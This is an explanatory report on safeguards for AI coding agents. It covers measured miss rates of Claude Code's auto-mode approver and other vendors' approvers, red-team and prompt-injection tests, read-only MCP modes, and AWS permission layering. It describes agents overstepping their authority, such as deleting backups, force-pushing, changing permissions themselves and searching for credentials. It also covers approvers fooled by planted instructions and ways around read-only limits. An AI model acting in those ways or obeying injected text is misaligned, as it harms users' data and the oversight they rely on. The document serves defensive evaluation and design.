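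Anthropic took the real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they weren't a random sample. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may well be harder for a model to notice too. Anthropic also used the sample to tune the first stage and to choose what the approver reads, which tends to make the measured rate lower than the rate on new cases. Both effects suggest that the true rate in March was above 17%.

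In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a code base), and the approver accepted this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the approver relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. For example, it could treat a developer's agreement to delete a test bucket as permission to delete the backups. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions to correct the error but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

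The false alarm rate also affects how to interpret reports from users. If the approver wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. In *Running auto mode in production*, a customer report published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the approver is useful. Those refusals could be largely false alarms, and someone would have to read them to rule that out.

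### Tests that Anthropic arranged

In mid-2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the approver would miss. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the approver more context, such as whether a repository was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

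Some of that improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had already studied. On a separate set that Apollo had withheld, the revised approver caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A miss rate of 12% would therefore fall to just under 8%, so the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Neither rate applies to ordinary work, because Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

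Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists the design questions the exercise raised. One is when to step in, since a dangerous change may enter a project long before anyone runs it. Another is how to get informed consent from a user whose task runs for days.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which relies on OpenAI's automated approver, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

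This result is weak evidence about the approver, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With auto mode off and all prompts skipped, attacks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts, or about 1 in 1,100. Attacks on the GPT model succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the sandbox and approver together prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

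Ten runs of the same scenario are also not independent tests, so zero successes is compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of scenarios, even if the 72 scenarios fairly represent the attacks that developers will meet. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the result. The software developer Willison (2026) wanted to believe the result but asked for more independent confirmation.

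Among flagged sessions from real use, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, all the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic does not report how often each mode's sessions are flagged. If its safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, perhaps because those sessions run longer, auto mode's rate would be lower without any gain in safety.

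### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, found a much worse result. It tested auto mode on 128 requests written so that the user's aim is clear but the exact target, extent or risk is not. The tasks, such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs, resemble Anthropic's logged cases. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority.

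Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind this figure: 115 unauthorised actions were allowed and 27 were blocked. Combined with the paper's rates, these counts imply that the approver reviewed and allowed 64 of the 115, and that the other 51 were edits to project files, which it never reviewed. Many of the edits occurred because the test environment lacked the usual command-line tool, so the agent changed the underlying files instead. An agent can't delete a cloud bucket by editing a local file, so the 70.3% miss rate among reviewed actions is more relevant to cloud work.

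The approver also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it reviewed, compared with 29.7% of the unauthorised ones, so on these tasks it could not distinguish between them. According to Machine Heart, the share of unauthorised actions it missed fell from 94.4% when the request concerned a single object to 77.6% when the request was broadest. This fits Anthropic's own account that the approver is better at recognising danger than consent.

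Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so their 81% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version of auto mode. Their result still matters for developers who write short requests about shared systems. Naming the branch, job or bucket in the request removes much of the ambiguity that the approver failed on.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a different weakness, scripts that the approver can't read. They used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can end in harm, and 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command starts a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each of the 102 had a matching task with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The researchers compared auto mode with their own approver, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed container, reports what changed,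 and restores the container if it blocks the command.

| Setting | Harm on SABER | Harm with hidden tools | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode made only a modest difference. On the hidden-tool tasks, its advantage over no approval was nine tasks out of 102, which could be due to chance. In one hidden-tool task, the user asked for a database migration, and the agent ran the project's migration command, which also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested.

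Greater strictness doesn't solve this. When Caper's model judged from the conversation alone, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report of actual effects, harm was 7.8% and the model blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins.

For the results in the table, Wu and colleagues used a GLM model as the agent and replaced Anthropic's approver model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so they tested auto mode's rules and inputs rather than the product developers use. The run without approval also used a different harness, which makes it harder to compare with the other runs. The comparison between auto mode and Caper is fairer because both ran inside Claude Code with the same models.

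Caper's method would help little with the backups. It can undo changes inside a container, but not a deletion in Amazon's storage. With the network switched off, as in the experiment, its report would show that the script tried to reach AWS, but not which files it would have deleted there.

### Approvers in other products

OpenAI's Auto-review has less to judge than auto mode because it reviews only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the approver allowed 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

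The approver's inputs also differ. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. It could in principle look up the age of the backups before deciding. Reading these inputs can also expose it to planted text and the agent's arguments. In their own tests, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where misleading material led it to approve commands it should have refused.

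Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that aimed to run code or send out data. The injection figure falls to 90.2% if destructive deletions and data tampering count as well. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious. Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions does not show that it is better than auto mode, which missed 17%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

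Auto-review interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one blocked action for one retry. The approver reviews the retry too, and can still refuse it if its policy does not let users authorize that kind of action.

The harness described in Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* also uses a model only as the last step. It first runs commands on an approved list, then runs what it can in a sandbox, and sends only the rest to the model. Cursor reports that the model blocks around 4% of what it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption. These figures measure convenience, not how many dangerous actions the model lets through.

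Mistral AI's Vibe has a similar option, smart approve, which judges a call based on the user's request and the tool's arguments. A flagged call runs only if the user confirms it. Mistral AI warns that a call judged safe still runs with the full access of the user's account, and it recommends manual approval or an isolated environment when working with sensitive credentials. Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, closely follows Claude Code. Its documentation page *Auto Mode* describes a second stage that reasons about calls that the first stage blocked, and the harness suspends broad allow rules as Claude Code does.

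### Where the default stands

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team plans and advised using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. By November it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan and cloud provider. Unattended runs and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode unless someone sets another mode.

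Anthropic still advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Under the default setting, a developer who wants to see such a change before it happens has to switch modes or write an ask rule, which still applies in auto mode. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure, such as Terraform or AWS, and checks each call by hand.

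## Read-only modes and what they leave open

A developer who wants to know why the storage bill rose doesn't need the agent to change anything. Read-only access would protect the backups without a person or a second model having to judge each command. But vendors use the term "read-only" for at least four different limits, and two of them have no effect on a shell command. All four also let the agent read data, which can itself cause harm.

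### Four limits with one name

One kind of read-only mode is a planning mode in the harness, such as Claude Code's plan mode. Snowflake's *Security best practices for CoCo CLI* recommends a similar mode for production. Because the harness also starts shell commands, a planning mode can cover those too, but only if the harness can tell which commands change something. CoCo's permission system, for example, sorts database statements by type and runs SELECT, SHOW and DESCRIBE without a prompt. Snowflake says that CoCo attempts to sort commands by risk, and warns that the feature is experimental. Planning mode also blocks changes only until the developer approves the plan.

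A tool server can instead offer only tools that read data. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) describes a test of GitHub's MCP server in this mode. When the tester requested the tool that creates a repository, the server returned an unknown-tool error. An agent with a shell could still create the repository through GitHub's command-line tool, using the login token on the machine.

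A cloud provider can also check each call to its own MCP servers and reject those to tools not labeled read-only. An administrator sets this policy, so the developer can't remove it by editing a local file. The policy covers only MCP tool calls, so it doesn't block shell commands that contact the cloud service directly.

The last kind of read-only limit is a database or cloud role without write permission. It holds whether the agent goes through a tool server or bypasses it, as long as the agent uses the restricted credential. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) argues that rules in the Kubernetes API server, which handles requests to a cluster, also apply when an agent bypasses the tool servers.

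| Kind of read-only | Who enforces it | Who can lift it | Does the direct path escape it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning mode | The harness | The developer | No, if the harness recognises commands that write |
| Server with only reading tools | The tool server | Whoever controls the server's settings, often the developer | Yes |
| Cloud policy on tool labels | The cloud provider | An administrator | Yes |
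| Role without write permission | The database or cloud service | An administrator, but the developer may be able to pick another credential | No, unless the command uses another credential |

### Google Cloud's deny policy

Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a complete example of a policy based on tool labels. An administrator can attach it to one project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation. It is a deny policy, which takes away a permission that someone's role would otherwise give them. The rule has four lines that matter:

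- `deniedPrincipals` sets who the rule applies to. The example names everyone, so it covers developers, administrators and automated accounts.
- `deniedPermissions` sets which permission they lose. Here it is `mcp.tools.call`, which a caller needs to use any tool on Google's MCP servers.
- `title` describes the condition for human readers and has no effect.
- `expression` sets when the rule applies. Without its prefixes, it is `getAttribute('tool.isReadOnly', false) == false`.

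In the expression, `getAttribute` looks up `tool.isReadOnly` for the tool the agent is trying to call. The `false` inside the brackets is the default, which the function returns if the tool has no such label. The expression then compares the result with `false`.

If the label is `true`, the two values differ, so the rule doesn't apply and the call can go ahead. If the label is `false`, they match, and Google Cloud rejects the call with an error. It also rejects the call if there is no label, because the function then returns the default, `false`. If the default were `true`, any tool whose author forgot the label would count as read-only.

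A call that this rule doesn't block still needs the usual permissions. In an example from Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management*, an agent requests the description of a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The call fails unless the caller has both `mcp.tools.call` and the ordinary BigQuery permission to read that description.

The policy's main weakness is that it can only restrict `mcp.tools.call`. Google's command-line tools rely on other permissions, so an agent that deletes a table from the shell never triggers the rule. The policy also doesn't cover MCP servers from other companies or Google's own Resource Manager server. It can't control the Resource Manager server because Google checks the tool-call permission on a project, and requests to that server don't belong to one.

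AWS similarly separates read-only tools from privileged ones in the MCP server for EKS, its managed Kubernetes service. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* lists a separate permission for calling each kind, so an administrator can grant one and withhold the other. The administrator can't limit these permissions to a particular cluster. To let an agent make changes on a test cluster but not in production, the administrator has to restrict the agent some other way, such as through the cluster's own access rules.

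### A general SQL tool beside a read-only one

BigQuery's MCP server has two tools for running SQL queries. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, `execute_sql` accepts any statement, including those that delete tables, while `execute_sql_readonly` accepts only SELECT statements. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* labels `execute_sql` as destructive and not read-only, and `execute_sql_readonly` as read-only and not destructive.

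The deny policy checks only the tool's label, so an agent that sends a harmless SELECT through `execute_sql` gets an error, while the same query succeeds through `execute_sql_readonly`. This is a minor inconvenience because the agent can switch tools, and Google already advises it in the tool descriptions to prefer the read-only one.

The protection therefore depends on two separate checks. Google's access system checks the label, and the BigQuery server checks that the statement is a SELECT. If the server accepted a statement it should have rejected, the label check would not catch the mistake, but a role without write access to the tables would stop the statement from changing them.

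Administrators can also allow tools by name, which is easier to get wrong. *Google details IAM conditions to tighten cloud access* (Tarre, 2026) reports an example from Google that limits an account to two BigQuery tools, the general SQL tool and the read-only one. The account still isn't read-only, because the general SQL tool can delete whatever the account's role allows.

A tool's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In a February 2026 version of Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, `execute_sql` accepted only SELECT statements. An administrator who allowed it by name then, as a safe way to query data, would now be allowing deletions unless the account's role forbids them. The deny policy would have prevented this, because Google labelled the tool as not read-only even when it accepted only SELECT statements.

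### Why "read" is hard to define

Google's reference gave a possible reason for that cautious label. A SELECT can call a remote function, which runs code outside the database, or a user-written Python function. Either can have side effects, so a query that looks like a read could change a record in another system. Google's current description of the read-only tool excludes stored procedures but doesn't mention remote functions. Removing write permission on the tables may not prevent such a change, because the function acts elsewhere. The agent's role should also lack permission to call these functions.

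A post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no labels for tools: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. All four are hints from the tool's author. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires harnesses to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the design, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a harness could use a label it can't trust.

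A harness may skip the approval prompt for a tool labelled read-only, so a false label could remove the prompt that might have revealed the problem. Missing labels should be less dangerous, since the protocol's default is that an unlabelled tool can write and destroy. But many servers ship without labels, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply that default. Google's policy mostly avoids the problem because Google writes both the tools and the labels, which is also why the policy can't extend to anyone else's server.

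Even an honest author can't label a tool accurately if it both reads and writes. Glama's *azmcp commands*, a copy of the command guide for Microsoft's Azure MCP server, explains that by default the server presents one tool for each Azure service, and each tool passes requests on to many operations. This keeps the number of tools under VS Code's limit of 128, but a single label then has to cover both listing files and deleting them. GitHub's server has separate tools for reading and writing issues, so each label can be correct. The AWS tool that runs whole Python scripts can only safely be labeled as able to write, and that label doesn't distinguish a script that lists buckets from one that empties them.

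A "non-destructive" mode restricts an agent less than a "read-only" mode, though the two are easy to confuse in a settings file. Archestra's *MCP Server for kubernetes management commands* describes a server whose non-destructive mode still lets an agent create and update resources on a cluster. An update can take a service offline by setting its number of running copies to zero, which Podala Narasimha's sample policy forbids agents to do. Archestra's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Kubernetes and OpenShift* describes another server, which has separate switches for read-only operation and for blocking destructive actions.

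### The setting in three widely used servers

GitHub, Supabase (a company that hosts Postgres databases) and Microsoft all offer a read-only setting for their MCP servers, but the settings work differently.

| Server | What the setting does | What stops a write | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Removes every tool without a read-only label | The MCP server | The token's full permissions |
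| Supabase | Runs all queries as a read-only database user | The database | The developer's other logins |
| Azure | Allows no write operations | The MCP server | The developer's Azure roles |

GitHub's read-only setting overrides all others, so a tool that can write stays off even if the developer requests it by name. The setting doesn't narrow the token's permissions, though. According to GitHub, the tools for reading and writing issues both need the broad `repo` permission, so a token that works for one works for the other. Classmethod's author therefore suggests combining read-only mode with a token with narrower permissions. The protocol's maintainers report that about 17% of users turn the mode on.

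Supabase's read-only setting is stronger for queries because the database itself rejects the write. But Supabase describes the setting only in terms of queries, and the server also has tools for other tasks, such as deploying functions. A developer who wants to rule those out should also switch off their tool groups. If a developer manually registers an application to sign in to the server, Supabase currently requires write access in every permission category, even if the agent will only read. Supabase advises against connecting the server to production and presents read-only mode as a fallback for people who must use real data.

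The Azure server uses the developer's own Azure login. Microsoft gives a separate label to tools whose responses may contain passwords or keys, and the server prompts the user to confirm before such a tool runs. This confirmation matters in read-only mode, which allows fetching a password because it is a read. A start-up option with "insecure" in its name turns the confirmation off.

A read-only switch can also have no effect. In March 2026 the contributor furkankoykiran (2026) reported that GitHub's server ignored its read-only start-up switch when it ran as a web service, so agents could still merge pull requests. A maintainer replied that this was not a mistake, since each user could request read-only mode. Within days the same maintainer, SamMorrowDrums (2026), had written a change that let users restrict their access further but not override the switch. Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix*,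 a copy of a developer note from the database company Neon, describes a similar fault, in which the server ignored the user's read-only choice for one sign-in method. Developers can check for such faults by attempting a harmless write on a test project with each sign-in method.

### What an agent can do by reading

Anything an agent reads goes to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. A copy may also stay on the developer's disk. CoCo, for example, saves conversations in the home directory unless the developer starts it in private mode, and its clear command clears only the screen. A single read-only query of a customer table may therefore leave copies of the rows in several places where the database's access rules don't apply.

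An agent that can read secrets can get around a read-only limit if it finds the password of an account with write permission, because it can then make changes through that account. Podala Narasimha therefore excludes secrets and service account tokens from read-only Kubernetes roles, along with the ability to run commands inside containers. An overeager agent may search for credentials even when no attacker is involved.

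Read-only queries can also cost money, and heavy ones can slow a production database for other users. BigQuery charges the project for queries even when they come through the read-only tool. Google's tools offer a dry run, which reports how much data a query would process, and a time limit after which BigQuery stops the job. However, the agent decides whether to use these options, so an administrator who wants a firm limit needs to set a quota.

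Prompt injection is the hardest of these risks to remove, because the agent has to read material that other people wrote. In Supabase's example, a customer puts instructions in a support ticket. When a developer asks an agent to read the ticket, the agent may follow the instructions and copy private data into a reply that the customer can see. Read-only mode would block the reply, because posting it means writing to the database. Willison accepts that this prevents one kind of data leak but still considers the remaining risk enormous.

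Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that makes such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A read-only database can contain both the private data and the untrusted content, and any web or shell tool in the same session can send the data out. The protocol's maintainers therefore treat the risk as a property of the whole session, which a label on a single tool can't describe.

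Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) names prompt injection as the main concern even in read-only mode. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to obey anything inside them, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. Both reduced the risk without eliminating it. The concern came from a demonstration, and at that time no Supabase customer had reported a leak through an MCP server. Trajectory Labs' later tests suggest that the size of the risk depends heavily on the model.

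Developers can reduce the exposure by giving the agent less to read and fewer tools. GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode that hides material in public repositories written by anyone without permission to push code there. GitHub also lets developers load individual tools, so someone who only needs to read files and pull requests can load two tools instead of the 27 that the standard groups would load.

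### Stored contents under two AWS policies

Two ready-made AWS policies with similar names differ on whether an agent can open stored files. AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* describes the policy of that name as giving read-only access to services and resources, which includes the contents of files in S3. AWS recommends a different policy for people who only need to list and describe resources, ViewOnlyAccess, which doesn't include permission to read the data.

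AWS maintains the ReadOnlyAccess policy, which had reached version 185 by May 2026. Customers can't edit it, so an agent's permissions can grow without the customer deciding to expand them. A company that wants a fixed set of permissions has to write its own policy.

In the storage example, either policy would stop the agent from deleting the backups. ReadOnlyAccess would let the agent open them to check whether they are obsolete, but a database backup may hold every customer's address, and the agent would be copying those addresses into its conversation to answer a question about cost. With ViewOnlyAccess, the agent could list the files with their sizes and dates, which is enough to find the bucket that grew. It couldn't confirm what the files contain, but the developer can do that before deciding what to delete. If the policy doesn't let the agent read the bill, the developer can paste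 in the figures.

ViewOnlyAccess can still expose sensitive data. A file name can include a customer's name, and developers sometimes put passwords in configuration settings that a describe command returns.

### Keeping sensitive data out of the conversation

It is best to remove sensitive data before a tool can return it. Supabase recommends connecting agents to databases with anonymised or obfuscated data. Where an agent needs real records, an administrator can create a view, a saved query that leaves out the sensitive columns, and let the agent's role read only that. For the storage bill, a prepared report of file sizes and dates would be enough, so the agent would need no access to the account.

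Masking secrets in a tool's output is less reliable, because it has to cover every tool that might return them. The Kubernetes server with the non-destructive mode masks secrets when an agent lists them but leaves them visible in logs, where applications often print them by accident. Microsoft's label for secrets signals that other software should clean a response before passing it to the model. The label is Microsoft's own addition to the protocol, so a harness from another company may ignore it.

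Some tasks require a credential that the agent does not need to see. Snowflake recommends storing such credentials in environment variables and referring to them by name in configuration files. This keeps passwords out of files the agent might open, but shell commands the agent runs can usually read the same variables.

In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool servers hold the cluster's credentials, and network rules leave the agent no route to the cluster except through those servers. The agent can request an action and receive the result without having the credentials. Because it can't bypass the servers, giving it only read tools limits it to reading. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works. The design assumes that the agent runs inside a managed cluster, and it is much harder to copy on a laptop, where the developer needs direct access for their own work.

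## Narrowing the credential the agent uses

Amazon S3 checks the credential on every request, so an agent using a role without delete permission can't delete the backups, however it sends the request, even if the developer approves the deletion without looking.

That protection depends on someone choosing the permissions well. Goodman's rule for AWS is to assume that an agent may use any permission it holds, which can lead to narrower permissions than asking only what the agent's job requires. The job of clearing out temporary files, for example, would seem to justify permission to delete files in S3. But an administrator who asks what happens if the agent mistakes production data for temporary files will allow deletion only in the temporary bucket. AWS permissions can name particular buckets, paths or tables, so the narrower permission takes only slightly more work to write.

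### A role for the agent

Goodman recommends that organisations create separate roles for agents, with fewer permissions than people in the same job have, and tell developers to use them. A developer assigns one of these roles to the agent by naming the role's profile in a tool server's settings. Those settings don't affect shell commands, which keep using the developer's default profile unless the developer also starts the harness with the agent's profile.

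Snowflake gives similar advice for its coding agent. A developer can connect to production through a read-only role and to the development system through a broader one. Snowflake advises never using the account administrator's role for routine work. It also recommends limiting each access token to a single role and setting it to expire within 90 days.

Agent roles tend to gain permissions over time because developers add them when an agent gets a new tool and rarely remove the old ones. A role that began as read-only can end up able to delete data in several services. Goodman suggests tagging every agent role, so that a central team can find them all, and reviewing their permissions each quarter.

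A role made for agents can also be too broad. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes the default role in AgentCore, the AWS service for hosting agents. Anyone who obtained one agent's credentials could use them to reach other agents in the same account and region, including their source code and stored conversations. The security company Zenity Labs reported the problem in December 2025, and AWS addressed the excess permissions in September 2026.

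At its 2026 re:Invent conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes this as replacing the practice of giving agents a human employee's permissions. A related preview feature can distinguish agents that share a role, but Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* reports that it supports only EKS and AgentCore. Developers who run agents on their own laptops still have to choose a role themselves.

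### Temporary credentials and session policies

When a program takes on a role, AWS gives it a temporary credential that lasts one hour by default and can be set as short as 15 minutes. An administrator can raise a role's maximum to as much as 12 hours. However, if a program uses one role to take on another, AWS limits the new credential to one hour, according to its *Methods to assume a role*. This limit will often apply to agents, because a developer who signs in through a company login usually has a role already.

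Automatic renewal makes expiry a weaker limit here too, and an agent can delete a bucket's contents in much less than 15 minutes. The credential's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime.

A program that requests a temporary credential can narrow it by sending a session policy with the request. For example, if a role can read and delete everything in S3 and the program attaches AWS's ReadOnlyAccess policy, the credential can only read. The role doesn't change, so another program can use it with a different policy or none. This means a company doesn't need to create a role for every tool, but it relies on each program to attach the right policy.

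### Permission boundaries and organisation-wide policies

A permissions boundary is attached to the role, so it applies to any program that assumes the role. It sets the maximum permissions the role can have but doesn't grant any. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user, Shirley, whose boundary allows only S3 and two other services. Her only ordinary policy allows her to create new users, which is outside the boundary, so she can't do anything.

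If a developer and an agent share a role, a boundary on that role restricts both. Goodman therefore considers boundaries most useful on roles that exist only for agents, where the security team can use them to limit the harm from a badly written role.

According to AWS, the main use of permissions boundaries is to limit the roles that developers create. Anyone who can create a role may be able to give it permissions they lack themselves, and an agent with a developer's credentials could do the same. In AWS's example, an administrator lets an employee called Zhang create users only if each new user has a specified boundary. When Zhang forgets to add it, AWS refuses to create the user. The administrator also has to forbid Zhang from editing or removing the boundary, since otherwise he could lift the limit.

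In AWS, an organisation can use a service control policy to cap permissions across a whole account, including for roles without a permissions boundary. A resource control policy also applies to callers from other accounts.

### How the layers combine

AWS refuses every request by default. It first checks all applicable policies and refuses the request if any of them explicitly denies it, then checks that each remaining layer allows the action (AWS, 2025). An agent with a temporary credential can usually take only the actions that the role, the permissions boundary, the session policy and the organisation's policies all allow, and that none of them explicitly denies.

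Suppose someone gave the agent's role a copy of a developer's permissions, which allow every action in S3 and reading the bill. The security team's boundary for agent roles allows reading in every service, including billing. The program that starts the agent adds a session policy that allows the agent to read the bill and to list and describe resources of any kind. The organisation's policy allows everything except deleting from the backup bucket.

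| Action | Role | Boundary | Session policy | Organisation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List buckets and file sizes | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read the bill | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Open a backup | Allows | Allows | Not listed | Allows | Refused |
| Delete a test file | Allows | Not listed | Not listed | Allows | Refused |
| Delete a backup | Allows | Not listed | Not listed | Denies | Refused |
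| List the databases | Not listed | Allows | Allows | Allows | Refused |

The agent can only answer the question about the bill, although the role was far too broad. In the last row, three layers allow the action, but AWS refuses it because the role never granted it.

Without the session policy, the agent could open the backups and copy customer data into its conversation. If the boundary were missing too, the agent could also delete the test file, and only the organisation's rule would protect the backups. If a company can maintain only one of these layers for its backups, the organisation's rule is the best choice, because it doesn't depend on which of the account's roles the agent ends up with.

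A bucket's own policy can create an exception to the usual rule. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account, a grant from either the role or the bucket is enough. If the bucket's policy names the agent's role, the boundary and session policy still apply. If it names the particular session, AWS allows the action even when the boundary and session policy don't list it. An explicit denial overrides the grant in both cases, so an administrator should explicitly deny anything that must never happen rather than rely on leaving the permission out.

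### Choosing a role once or for each call

Which of these layers a company can use depends on whether it controls the agent's code. With a ready-made assistant such as Claude Code or Kiro, the developer picks a role in the settings, and the assistant uses it for every call. Goodman notes that a company can't make such an assistant attach session policies as it works, so the company has to set the limits before the assistant starts. It relies on the developer to choose the role, but it can enforce boundaries and organisation-wide policies without the developer's cooperation.

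A developer can get part of the benefit by hand, by using AWS's command-line tool to request a temporary credential with a session policy and starting the assistant with it. But the same policy covers the whole session. If the developer investigates the bill in the morning and deploys a new version in the afternoon, either the policy must allow both jobs or the developer must restart the assistant with another credential.

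A company that writes its own agent can have the code request a new credential for each tool call. A tool that reports on storage gets a credential that can only list files, and a clean-up tool gets one that can delete from a single test bucket. People can review this code, which sets the permissions for whichever tool the model chooses. The same method works in an MCP server that the company writes or modifies. It doesn't work in the servers that AWS hosts, because they use the developer's credentials as they are.

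The agent still needs a standing role to request the narrower credentials. Goodman recommends giving this role little beyond that ability and the permissions every operation needs, such as writing logs. If the agent also has a general shell tool in the same environment, commands run in that shell may be able to use the standing role directly and avoid the narrowing. A company that relies on separate credentials for each tool should therefore remove the shell or run it in a separate environment.

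AWS also recommends narrowing access to match the person making the request. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes AWS's example of a customer database that Sales and Finance staff query through the same agent. Each employee's sign-in token includes their department, and the database returns only that department's records. Even if prompt injection redirects the agent, it can't fetch Finance data for someone in Sales. AWS says its filter for document collections is weaker because it works inside the application, and recommends separate collections where data must be kept strictly separate.

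This approach prevents an agent from exceeding its user's permissions, which is the main danger when many people share one powerful agent. It doesn't help with an agent on a developer's laptop, which has the same permissions as the developer.

### What a browser sign-in approves

When a developer connects an agent to the AWS MCP Server through the browser and approves the request, AWS issues an access token and a refresh token. The agent uses the access token, which lasts up to an hour, to make requests, and the refresh token to get the next access token. Each refresh token works once, and AWS replaces it after each use, so the agent can stay connected without another sign-in as long as its current refresh token is valid.

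The agent uses whatever identity the developer signed in with. The sample log entries in AWS's guide record an approval by a user whose role is called Admin. A developer who approved the agent while signed in as an administrator would connect it with administrator access, and the approval would look the same as one given under a read-only role.

Signing in this way requires two permissions that ordinary users don't have by default, so an administrator controls who may connect agents. Programs that already hold AWS credentials can get an access token without a browser or a person's approval, so the browser page is a consent gate only for agents that start without credentials.

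If the developer withdraws consent by revoking the refresh token, AWS issues no new access tokens, but the existing one works until it expires, which may take up to an hour. To stop the agent at once, an administrator has to add a rule that denies all requests from that sign-in session.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* argues that a sign-in establishes who is asking but not what the agent may do. It gives a first-hand account of testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request.

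The article proposes a much narrower approval that would record the agent, the user's account, the resource and a single permitted action. The system would accept it once, and it would expire if unused. A different resource or level of access would need a new approval. For the storage bill, the approval might permit one deletion of a named set of files. Two existing standards provide some of what is needed. OAuth Token Exchange can record both the agent and the person it acts for, and Rich Authorization Requests can describe one action on one resource.

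After an AWS sign-in, by contrast, the developer still depends on the harness to ask before running the deletion. The author also points out that an approval offers no protection if the agent can click the button itself, as it could on a laptop where it controls the browser. For risky actions, they recommend a confirmation that an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key the user unlocks on a device).

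### Keeping the real key away from the agent

An agent can sometimes do its work without holding the user's own credential. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, Anthropic puts each session in its own virtual machine with a limited credential. Requests to GitHub go through a proxy outside the machine, which replaces the limited credential with the user's real token. The agent can't reveal the real token because it never enters the machine.

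The proxy alone would still let the agent do anything on GitHub that the real token permits. Anthropic therefore lets the agent push code only to the branch it is working on, and also restricts network access by default. A company that hosts the sessions itself has to provide these protections. Claude Code's Remote Control feature shows a similar web page, but the agent runs on the developer's own computer, where it can reach the credentials it inherits from the developer.

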